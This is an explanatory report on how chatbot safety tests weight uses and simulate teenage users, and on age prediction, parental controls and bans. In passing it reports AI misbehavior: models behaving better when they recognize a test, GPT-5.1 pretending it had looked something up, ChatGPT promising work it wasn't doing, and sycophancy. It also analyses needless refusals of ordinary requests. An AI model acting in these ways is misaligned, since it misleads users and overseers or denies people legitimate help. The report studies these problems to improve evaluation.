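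Yu and colleagues reweighted published results for an older model, Claude 3 Haiku. It had refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, so it looked about equally safe on both. The researchers then multiplied the share of requests it had not refused by how common each kind of request was in WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations. This gave about one failure per 100,000 messages for self-harm and seven for hate. (Their results for violence and sexual content don't match the inputs they list, apparently because they swapped two of the figures.)

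A developer who prioritized by frequency alone would therefore work on hate before self-harm. But self-harm would come first if failures involving it were more than about six times as severe as those involving hate, which seems likely since a self-harm failure could contribute to a death.

Reweighting can't correct for a use that a test left out entirely, because there is no failure rate to multiply by that use's share. If nobody tested emotional conversations in the example, the model's failure rate on them could be anything from 0% to 100%. The overall failure rate would then be between 0.98% and 2.98%, but expected harm would be about 100 times as high at the top of that range as at the bottom. A developer who reports the 1% from ordinary conversations as the overall rate is assuming that the model fails equally often in emotional conversations, including those with suicidal users.

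Reweighting also requires knowing the share of each use, and existing estimates differ widely. The 2025 figure for relationships and personal reflection on ChatGPT was 1.9%, while about 10% of publicly shared ChatGPT conversations were emotional. If the true share in the example were 10% rather than 2%, expected harm would be almost five times as high with no change in the model's behavior.

The number of people who use a product can also affect potential harm more than small differences between models do. Yu and colleagues estimated how much harm inadequate replies might do to American teenagers who turn to chatbots after a suicide attempt that caused an injury. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below a "good" standard of counseling in 12.5% of cases. But the researchers assumed that ChatGPT reached 59% of teenagers and Claude 3%, so their estimate of potential harm was about 14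 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That estimate also rests on an assumption about how chatbots are used. The researchers had no data on how often teenagers discuss suicide attempts with chatbots, so they used survey figures on how common attempts are. Teenagers who have attempted suicide may be much more or much less likely than others to confide in a chatbot. The researchers present the result as an illustration, not a count of teenagers harmed.

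### When a test leads to needless refusals

Developers can also overestimate a use. Suppose that the developer in the example believes that 20% of conversations are emotional, when the true share is still 2%. It considers a safeguard that would prevent three-quarters of emotional failures but would also refuse 5% of ordinary requests by mistake. In a million conversations:

| | If 20% are emotional | If 2% are emotional |
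|---|---|---|
| Emotional failures prevented | 60,000 | 6,000 |
| Ordinary requests refused by mistake | 40,000 | 49,000 |

The developer expects the safeguard to prevent three failures for every two needless refusals, but it would actually refuse about eight ordinary requests for each failure it prevents. A student who can't get help with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* because it mentions suicide would be one of the 49,000. The safeguard could be worthwhile only if an emotional failure is more than about eight times as bad as a needless refusal.

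The way a test is scored can hide this problem. If a benchmark counts every refusal as safe, a chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect score. When people use a chatbot for emotional support, a refusal may itself be harmful, since someone who has just described suicidal thoughts needs a reply. Chacón Sartori therefore includes excessive caution among the failures that EMPATH measures.

Anthropic tested whether its models would change course in old conversations where Claude may have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better score to training that emphasized pushback. It had reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5 because the pushback could feel excessive to users. A developer that judged its models only by this test would end up with a chatbot that argues too much in other conversations.

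Including harmless requests in a safety test shows how often a model refuses needlessly. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 on harmless messages about topics such as suicide prevention research, and it refused fewer than one in 1,000. But these were single messages, so the result doesn't show whether the model becomes overcautious later in a conversation.

### Simulated teenagers

Researchers can test longer conversations without recruiting vulnerable people by having one model play the user. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for users aged 13 to 17. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which had 106 scenarios about urgent dangers, health advice, and identity and relationships. The researchers expanded these into 983 versions by varying the teenager's behavior. GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenager in conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 chatbots. Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded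 the 32,555 conversations against 22 safety criteria.

Each chatbot went through the scenarios twice, once with no added instructions and once with a "teen-aware" prompt. The prompt said the user was 13 to 17 and instructed the chatbot to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people and avoid fostering emotional dependence.

| Failure rate | No added prompt | Teen-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
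| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

Telling a chatbot that it was talking to a teenager made a large difference overall, but none for indirect signs of suicide risk. The prompt worked best for behavior that it explicitly told the chatbots to avoid. Some chatbots recorded their reasoning before replying, which suggests why hints were harder for them to handle. At the start of a conversation, these chatbots nearly always mentioned the worrying details the teenager had given in their reasoning, but they treated only 69% of those details as a safety concern.

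For the 43.3% figure, the researchers counted a failure if a chatbot failed a criterion in any version of a scenario, and scenarios had about nine versions on average. The figure is therefore not the share of conversations with teenagers in which chatbots fail. Without the prompt, the failure rate was 19.9% in versions where the teenager accepted help and 23.7% in versions where the teenager declined it. All the scenarios also concerned sensitive subjects, so the results are weak evidence of how chatbots respond to a teenager who wants help with chemistry.

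Mock and colleagues also measured how much the results depended on the simulated teenager's behavior. They copied a partial conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. Without the teen-aware prompt, failures on emotional dependence were 17.6 percentage points more common when the teenager declined outside help than when the teenager accepted it. Failures on mental health diagnosis rose by 11.8 points when the teenager pushed back against the chatbot's refusal to give one. A test in which every teenager accepts advice would miss these failures.

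Nobody knows how often real teenagers behave in these ways. If 15% of them pushed back, the average increase in diagnosis failures would be about 1.8 points, but if half did, it would be 5.9. Simulating users therefore also involves assuming how people use chatbots. The clinicians' idea of how teenagers talk also comes largely from their patients, who may differ from teenagers who confide in a chatbot and never see a clinician.

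The researchers checked the simulation by having clinicians rate GPT-5.6 Terra for realism. Seven of the 12 ratings were "very realistic" and five were "mostly realistic", but no teenagers took part. The automated grader agreed with most clinicians on 91% of judgments, though most of those judgments were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 judgments about the quality of a response, agreement was only moderate, at 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

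Another limitation is that the researchers tested the models through APIs, the interfaces that software developers use. The apps that teenagers open may add their own instructions, filters and crisis messages, so their failure rates could be lower. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) notes that most benchmarks rely on APIs, and compares API results with results from chat interfaces to see what the benchmarks miss.

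### Simulated users in Mexican Spanish

EMPATH also has a model play someone seeking emotional support. It contains 140 scenarios and 34 user profiles, including minors, older adults and people in rural areas. In one scenario, a woman insists she is fine but mentions that she hasn't eaten in three days and has given away her cat. A grading model reads the whole conversation and scores the chatbot from 1 to 10 on 19 measures, such as whether it detects a crisis and whether it fosters dependency.

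Chacón Sartori designed EMPATH to test chatbots as people actually encounter them, with the company's own instructions and filters. But the published study tested three models without these, and only in Mexican Spanish. Each model had one conversation per measure:

| Model | Average score | Average under a stricter scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.79 | 6.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.63 | 7.63 |
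| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.05 | 6.84 |

The stricter method replaced an overall score on each measure with five yes-or-no questions, and that change alone put Claude ahead of GPT-5.5. The averages also give all 19 measures equal weight. If a model's score for providing crisis resources fell from 10 to 2, its average would drop by only 0.42 points, the same as if its score for staying in the right language had fallen that far. The formula for expected harm would give these two failures very different weights.

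One conversation per measure is too few for firm conclusions about any model. When Chacón Sartori repeated the test five times, Claude's score for providing crisis resources ranged from 2 to 10. GPT-5.5 scored 6 for detecting a crisis in the original test but averaged 9.4 in the repeats. This variation is also a safety problem, because a person in crisis gets only one of those conversations.

Nobody independently checked whether EMPATH's simulated users resemble real people in distress. Chacón Sartori also works for MindSurf, which developed an earlier test that supplied some of the measures, although none of the three models was a MindSurf product. For now, EMPATH is more useful for finding chatbots' weaknesses than for ranking them.

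### What benchmark developers use themselves

*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who had developed safety benchmarks. The interviews took place between November 2025 and January 2026, when four of the five worked in industry. The interviewees hoped that benchmarks would help people measure progress, compare models and hold companies accountable, but they did not use published benchmarks in their own safety work.

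Those in industry described internal tests that drew on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. One called this "a developing ecosystem which constantly adapts". By contrast, only one of the five regularly updated a published benchmark. Another had planned to but lost the incentive because nobody reported whether or how people were using it.

The interviews suggest a reason why public and internal tests come to differ. A company can see when people start using its chatbot in a new way and add that use to its tests. People who write public benchmarks usually can't see this change, so their benchmarks continue to reflect how people used chatbots when the benchmarks came out. Legislators and parents mostly see the public results. However, the five interviewees, whom the researchers found through their own contacts and social media, can't represent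 the whole field, and some companies do publish benchmark scores.

### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can avoid inventing users by basing safety tests on real conversations. OpenAI says many of its traditional safety tests draw on real ChatGPT use. These include its "Challenging Prompts", a collection of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes a newer method at OpenAI. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and have an unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as encouraging emotional reliance or reinforcing delusions. Because the conversations are a random sample, the share of bad replies serves as a forecast of how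 common they will be after release. The researchers later checked their forecasts against real use. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

The simulation was much better than the Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Among kinds of prohibited content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the Challenging Prompts were right in seven. Both tests used real prompts, but people had selected the Challenging Prompts for their difficulty, so they no longer resembled ordinary use.

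The simulation was worse at predicting emotional problems. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast that 10.6 of every 100,000 replies would encourage unhealthy reliance, but the rate after release was 32.1. Assuming the previous model's rate of 12.6 would have been slightly more accurate. Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, the simulation's forecasts of exact rates were no better on average than assuming nothing would change.

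One possible reason is that the new model wrote only one reply in each conversation, while an older model had written the earlier ones. This setup would miss a model that gradually leads people to depend on it. But simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to technical differences between the simulation and the real product.

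The rate of 32.1 per 100,000 replies also depends on both how often people have emotional conversations and how often the model fails in them. If 2% of replies were in emotional conversations and all the failures occurred there, the model would have failed in 1.6% of its replies in those conversations. A developer who saw only the overall rate of 0.03% might dismiss the problem.

Real conversations can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had looked something up. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated replies would have caught this before release, though they ran it only afterward. Real conversations are also harder for a model to recognize as a test, which matters because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. When asked to tell tests from real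 use, GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes another way to find unexpected problems. Models searched past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, then looked for anything ChatGPT had done to cause it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behavior. In one, ChatGPT helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry, and in another it promised for hours to deliver work that it wasn't doing.

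This method would have been less likely to detect the flattery in the GPT-4o update, because people often enjoy being flattered. It could also easily miss someone who grows happier as a chatbot encourages their delusion.

Conversation records can also show which tests are missing. In its 2026 study of personal guidance, Anthropic found people asking about medication doses, infant care and immigration. Some of them said they couldn't get or afford professional help. Anthropic now plans to create tests for high-stakes questions like these.

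### The cost to privacy

These methods require software to process the full text of private conversations. OpenAI automatically removed account identifiers and identifying details from the conversations before Williams and colleagues used them, and the researchers published only totals. But even without names, a detailed account of a divorce, a rare illness and a job in a small town could identify a person to anyone who knows them.

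OpenAI also left out users who don't allow it to use their data to improve its models, and Temporary Chats, which people may choose for their most private questions. This protects those users but makes the test less representative. If the sample in the earlier example were missing half of the emotional conversations but none of the ordinary ones, a developer would underestimate expected harm by almost half.

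When Anthropic tests with real conversations, it uses only those that people have sent in as feedback. This gives users more control, but someone in a crisis may not think to send theirs in.

Outside researchers generally can't get private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether WildChat could be used instead of private conversations. Williams and colleagues report that forecasts based on WildChat were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to distinguish common problems from rare ones.

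WildChat is a less promising source of data on emotional use because few of its users came back for a second conversation. It also dates from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of the conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled contained at most two user messages.

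## How mistaken beliefs weaken or misdirect age protections

A chatbot can treat teenagers more carefully only if the company behind it knows which users are teenagers. The teen-aware prompt that Mock and colleagues tested reduced failures overall, but it told the chatbot the user's age. In a real product, the age has to come from the child, a parent or a guess based on behavior. Companies and schools can also try to keep children out. All of these approaches rely on assumptions about how children use chatbots, and they fail for children who don't behave as expected.

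### Parental controls

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*, either a parent or a teenager can invite the other to connect their accounts. Once the accounts are connected, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off features such as image generation, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. Parents can't read the conversations.

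The controls therefore work only if the parent knows that the child uses ChatGPT, the parent has an account too (a requirement Consumer Reports points out), and the child agrees to connect. The gap between parents' and teenagers' answers to Pew suggests that many parents don't know their children use it. Suppose 100 teenagers use ChatGPT and the parents of 70 know about it. If half of those parents send an invitation and four in five of their children accept, only 28 of the 100 teenagers will have parental controls.

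OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many families have connected their accounts. That number would mean little without the number of teenagers who use ChatGPT, which Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, citing The Wall Street Journal, puts at around 100 million a week. A million connected teenagers would be only 1% of that total.

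The families that don't connect probably differ from those that do. Teenagers who confide in ChatGPT have more reason to refuse a parent's invitation, and parents who send invitations are probably more likely to have already discussed chatbots with their children. In Common Sense Media's census (2026), more than four in ten children said no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety.

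Character.AI's reports for parents depend even more on the child. Teenagers turn them on in their own settings, according to THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). A teenager needs the parent's confirmation to stop the reports later, but not to leave them off in the first place.

Linking a teen's account to a parent's doesn't guarantee that the parent will receive alerts. For *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of Common Sense Media, explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. None of these conversations triggered an alert. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and spent 15 minutes talking about cutting herself.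 The institute received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, and that much of the testing may therefore have ended too early. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough. If so, the delay doesn't explain all the missing alerts, although the test was too small to show how often alerts fail in real families.

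The risk of false alerts may give OpenAI a reason to wait for a pattern before alerting a parent. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of all users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If the rate were the same among teenagers, a detector that caught 90% of these cases and wrongly flagged 1% of other teenagers would send about seven false alerts for every correct one. Waiting would reduce false alerts, but parents would not be alerted right away when a teenager first mentions suicide to ChatGPT.

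### Stated age

Anyone who tells OpenAI that they are 13 to 17 gets ChatGPT for Teens, a more restricted version that the company began rolling out in August 2026. This relies on honest answers, but teenagers who answer honestly can't do some of what adults can. A 10-year-old has even more reason to lie, because the teen version is meant for people 13 and older.

Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) describes a study of children's devices in which 20% of preteens had used generative AI apps. Some may have lied about their age, while others may have used a parent's account, which gives the child the adult version even though the age on it is accurate for the parent.

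OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many minors give a false age. It does, however, use other information to look for them.

### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on January 20, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model uses how long an account has existed, what times of day it is active, how its use changes over time and what age the user gave. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user talks about. OpenAI updates its predictions, so an account that has had the adult version for a year can still lose it.

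If the model estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT switches the account to the teen version and notifies the user. OpenAI says it also chooses the safer version when it isn't confident about someone's age. The account stays open, but several things change:

- ChatGPT limits graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play.
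- OpenAI's rules tell the model not to call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings, as Lauren Jonas, its head of youth and families, explained in an interview quoted by Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*.
- When a user seems to be taking a shortcut on homework, ChatGPT can steer them to Study Mode, which gives hints and asks questions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).
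- The account no longer shows ads.

An adult can appeal through the account settings. Persona, an identity-verification company, asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. It sends OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age, but not the images, which it deletes within seven days. Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting their age.

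Using topics and times of day to estimate age makes sense only if teenagers and adults use ChatGPT differently. On average, they probably do. But a parent checking a child's algebra or a teacher writing a quiz may be mistaken for a student, and a 16-year-old who asks about relationships and rent but never about homework may be mistaken for an adult. The model could be worst at identifying teenagers who rarely use ChatGPT for school, including some who mainly confide in it. OpenAI hasn't published error rates for different kinds of use, so this is unconfirmed.

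Some adults, including paying subscribers, have ended up in the teen version of ChatGPT, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*. Several objected to proving their age with a selfie, and one threatened to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked them to. These complaints don't show how often the mistake happens.

The Youth AI Safety Institute looked for the opposite mistake. Its testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. This result is hard to interpret because the testers were only posing as children, and a model that relied mostly on behavior might have correctly classified them as adults. Still, OpenAI says it chooses the safer version when it is unsure of a user's age, and a user's claim to be 13 seems like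 a good reason for doubt.

### How many flagged accounts belong to adults

The only public accuracy figure comes from The Wall Street Journal, which reported that OpenAI's system at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. With 100 million minors using ChatGPT each week, that would be about 12 million of them. OpenAI told the newspaper that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

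It is unclear whether the 12% error rate was calculated for all minors, including those who gave their real age. If it was, the system misses a much larger share of those who lied. For example, if 60 of every 100 minors gave their real age and the system classified all of them correctly, its 12 mistakes would all be among the other 40, and it would miss 30% of the minors it was designed to find.

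OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how often it mistakes adults for minors. Even if it had, that rate alone wouldn't show how many of the flagged accounts belong to adults, which also depends on how many users are minors. If *p* is the share of users who are minors, *s* the share of minors whom the system flags and *f* the share of adults whom it flags by mistake, then:

**share of flagged accounts that belong to adults = (1 − *p*) × *f* ÷ [(1 − *p*) × *f* + *p* × *s*]**

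Here are the results for a system that flags 90% of minors and 5% of adults, on a product with a billion users:

| Share of users who are minors | Minors flagged | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Flagged accounts that belong to adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 million | 20 million | 40 million | 18% |
| 10% | 90 million | 10 million | 45 million | 33% |
| 5% | 45 million | 5 million | 47.5 million | 51% |
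| 2% | 18 million | 2 million | 49 million | 73% |

The system is equally good at telling minors from adults in every row. But the share of flagged accounts that belong to adults rises from a third when minors are 10% of users to just over half when minors are 5%. A developer, regulator or parent therefore needs to know the share of minors before judging whether a 5% error rate is acceptable.

The share of ChatGPT users who are minors is uncertain. The reported 100 million minors would be about 12.5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025, or about 8% of the 1.2 billion reported in OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* (October 2026). With the error rates in the example, between 28% and 38% of flagged accounts would belong to adults, depending on that share.

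A company can't find the share of minors by counting flagged accounts. If 10% of users are minors, the system in the example flags 13.5% of all accounts, which overstates the number of minors by more than a third. To correct for this, the company would need to know the real ages of a representative sample of users. Such a sample is hard to get because the users least willing to prove their age may be the ones lying about it.

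### The postponed adult mode

A minor whom OpenAI mistakes for an adult currently gets the ordinary version of ChatGPT, which restricts erotic content. OpenAI had planned an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations, which would have made such mistakes more serious.

Sam Altman announced an adult mode for ChatGPT in October 2025, and OpenAI intended to launch it early in 2026. In January, the company's advisory council on wellbeing unanimously opposed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The council warned that users could become emotionally dependent and that minors would find a way to access it. In March, OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely and said it would wait for long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and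 employees raise red flags*. The mode still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

A 12% error rate would have given about 12 million minors access to erotic chats, but they might not all have used it. Engadget wrote that millions of minors would have been "accessing erotic chats", but if one in ten had tried them, the number would have been 1.2 million. References in the app's code suggest that OpenAI planned a separate age check, which could have reduced the number further.

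The 12% figure could also have proved too low after launch. An adult mode would have given teenagers a new reason to pass as adults, and some would have learned how. Age-prediction tests run before launch wouldn't have measured this.

### Break reminders and study settings

In October 2026, OpenAI published its first figures on how teenagers use ChatGPT. Teenagers spent an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without stopping. A company that showed break reminders only every three hours, the minimum under California's SB 243, would therefore reach very few teenagers. OpenAI shows its own reminders more often.

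In the study that Contemporary Pediatrics describes, average use of generative AI was 2.37 minutes a day, 13 times the median of 0.18 minutes, so a small number of children accounted for much of the time. The low average therefore doesn't show that heavy use is negligible or harmless. If OpenAI counted the accounts it classifies as under 18, its figures leave out minors it mistook for adults and include adults it mistook for minors.

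OpenAI also reported that teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared. The company presented this as evidence that the reminders work, but many of those conversations would have ended soon anyway. If 40% would have stopped within five minutes without a reminder, the reminder made a difference in fewer than 10%. OpenAI could measure the reminders' effect by randomly delaying some of them and comparing how long the conversations last.

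Study Mode may help a student who is stuck and wants to learn, but it won't stop one who only wants to finish the assignment. Parents can schedule hours when new chats start in this mode, but the Youth AI Safety Institute found that teenagers could leave it by deleting the "@study" prefix from their message. They could also skip the tutoring by choosing a "Show me the answer" option.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats

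In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would no longer let users under 18 have open-ended chats, as Axios' *AI is changing childhood. The guardrails aren't ready* (2025) reports. The ban targets companionship and romantic role-play, but it also stops teenagers from inventing adventure stories with a character or practicing a foreign language. Zhang and colleagues surveyed adult Character.AI users and found that few used chatbots mainly for companionship, though teenagers' reasons may differ.

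The ban may also have sent some teenagers to other products, but there seems to be no published evidence on how many moved. They would have had plenty of alternatives. In the study of children's devices, seven of the 17 generative AI apps that at least ten children used were marketed for companionship, and nearly four-fifths of the generative AI users had used ChatGPT.

Character.AI's records can't show whether teenagers stopped seeking company from chatbots after the ban. Suppose 100 teenagers used to seek company there. After the ban, 40 stop seeking it from chatbots, 35 switch to another app and 25 open new accounts claiming to be adults. The company would see 100 fewer minors in open-ended chats, even though 60 still talk to a companion chatbot. Researchers would need records from the children's devices, covering several apps before and after the ban, and would have to compare these children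 with others who had never used Character.AI.

### School bans

The two largest US school districts announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

Such bans make most sense as a response to students having AI do their work, but they also stop students from asking for a practice quiz or another explanation of fractions. A school that wants to prevent only the first kind of use could restrict AI for graded writing and allow it for practice, though teachers would then have to tell the two apart.

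Schools have much less control over what students do at home, where a student who can't open ChatGPT on a school laptop can use it on a phone. In the study of children's devices, 21.3% of participants used generative AI during school hours and 25.5% used it after school. Some children did both, so these figures don't show how much use a school ban could prevent.

New York's ban leaves out high schools, where AI use is probably most common. In the same study, about 50% of midteens had used generative AI apps, compared with 20% of preteens. Exempting high schools could still be the right choice if the district mainly wants younger children to learn to read, write and calculate without help, but it would be a poor one if the aim were to reach as many users as possible.

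These bans are too recent for there to be much evidence of their effects. The districts would learn more by comparing students' supervised work from before and after the ban than by asking students whether they have stopped.

### How strict the limits should be

The strongest argument for strict limits is that some possible harms are irreversible. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions on suicide, according to ConnectSafely's *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters*. OpenAI disputes their account and said in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, PolitiFact reports. Both claims could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and give dangerous help in another.

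Common Sense Media's *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* (2026) holds that AI companionship isn't safe for anyone under 18. This position supports banning companion apps for minors, or stopping a general-purpose chatbot from acting as a friend, but not necessarily keeping teenagers away from a chatbot they use for chemistry. The Youth AI Safety Institute nonetheless wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe.

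The institute bases this on tests that used more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen version came out. After the release, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than a quarter of the mental health cases where the institute thought it should have. The institute gets some of its funding from AI companies, including makers of products it evaluates, but says they have no control over its results. The failure rates come from difficult prompts, so they don't describe ordinary conversations, but they are good evidence that the teen version isn't reliable in a crisis.

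Keeping teenagers off chatbots would also take away the uses they report most. McClain and colleagues found that 57% of American teenagers had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for schoolwork and 47% for fun, far more than had sought emotional support or advice. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) found that learning and looking things up were by far the most common uses among teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France. Students with nobody at home to help with homework would probably lose the most.

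Some uses are hard to count as either a benefit or a danger. In Common Sense Media's census, more than half of the children who used AI had asked it about their health or body. A wrong answer about medication could hurt a child. But some of these children may have been too embarrassed to ask an adult, and a ban wouldn't necessarily make them more willing to.

Strict limits also take some privacy from adults. In September 2025, OpenAI said it would put safety "ahead of privacy and freedom for teens", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025). But a company can't exclude minors without also deciding who is an adult. In the earlier example, if 10% of users are minors, 45 million adults would have to submit a selfie or an ID to regain access. If the company instead required proof of age from everyone, all 900 million adults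 would have to provide it. That would probably catch many more minors, but adults without an ID, or with good reasons to stay anonymous, could lose access.

A ban could even increase harm if enough teenagers returned with adult accounts. If the adult version is *r* times as risky for a teenager as the teen version, banning all the teenagers a company has identified increases total harm when more than 1/*r* of them return this way. For example, if the adult version is three times as risky, the ban increases harm when more than a third return. If the teen version is no safer than the adult one, a ban can't increase harm in this way, although teenagers could still move to a more dangerous app. The institute's finding that some protections got worse in the teen version therefore strengthens its case for a temporary ban. But nobody appears to have measured how many teenagers would return or how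 much safer the teen version is in ordinary use.
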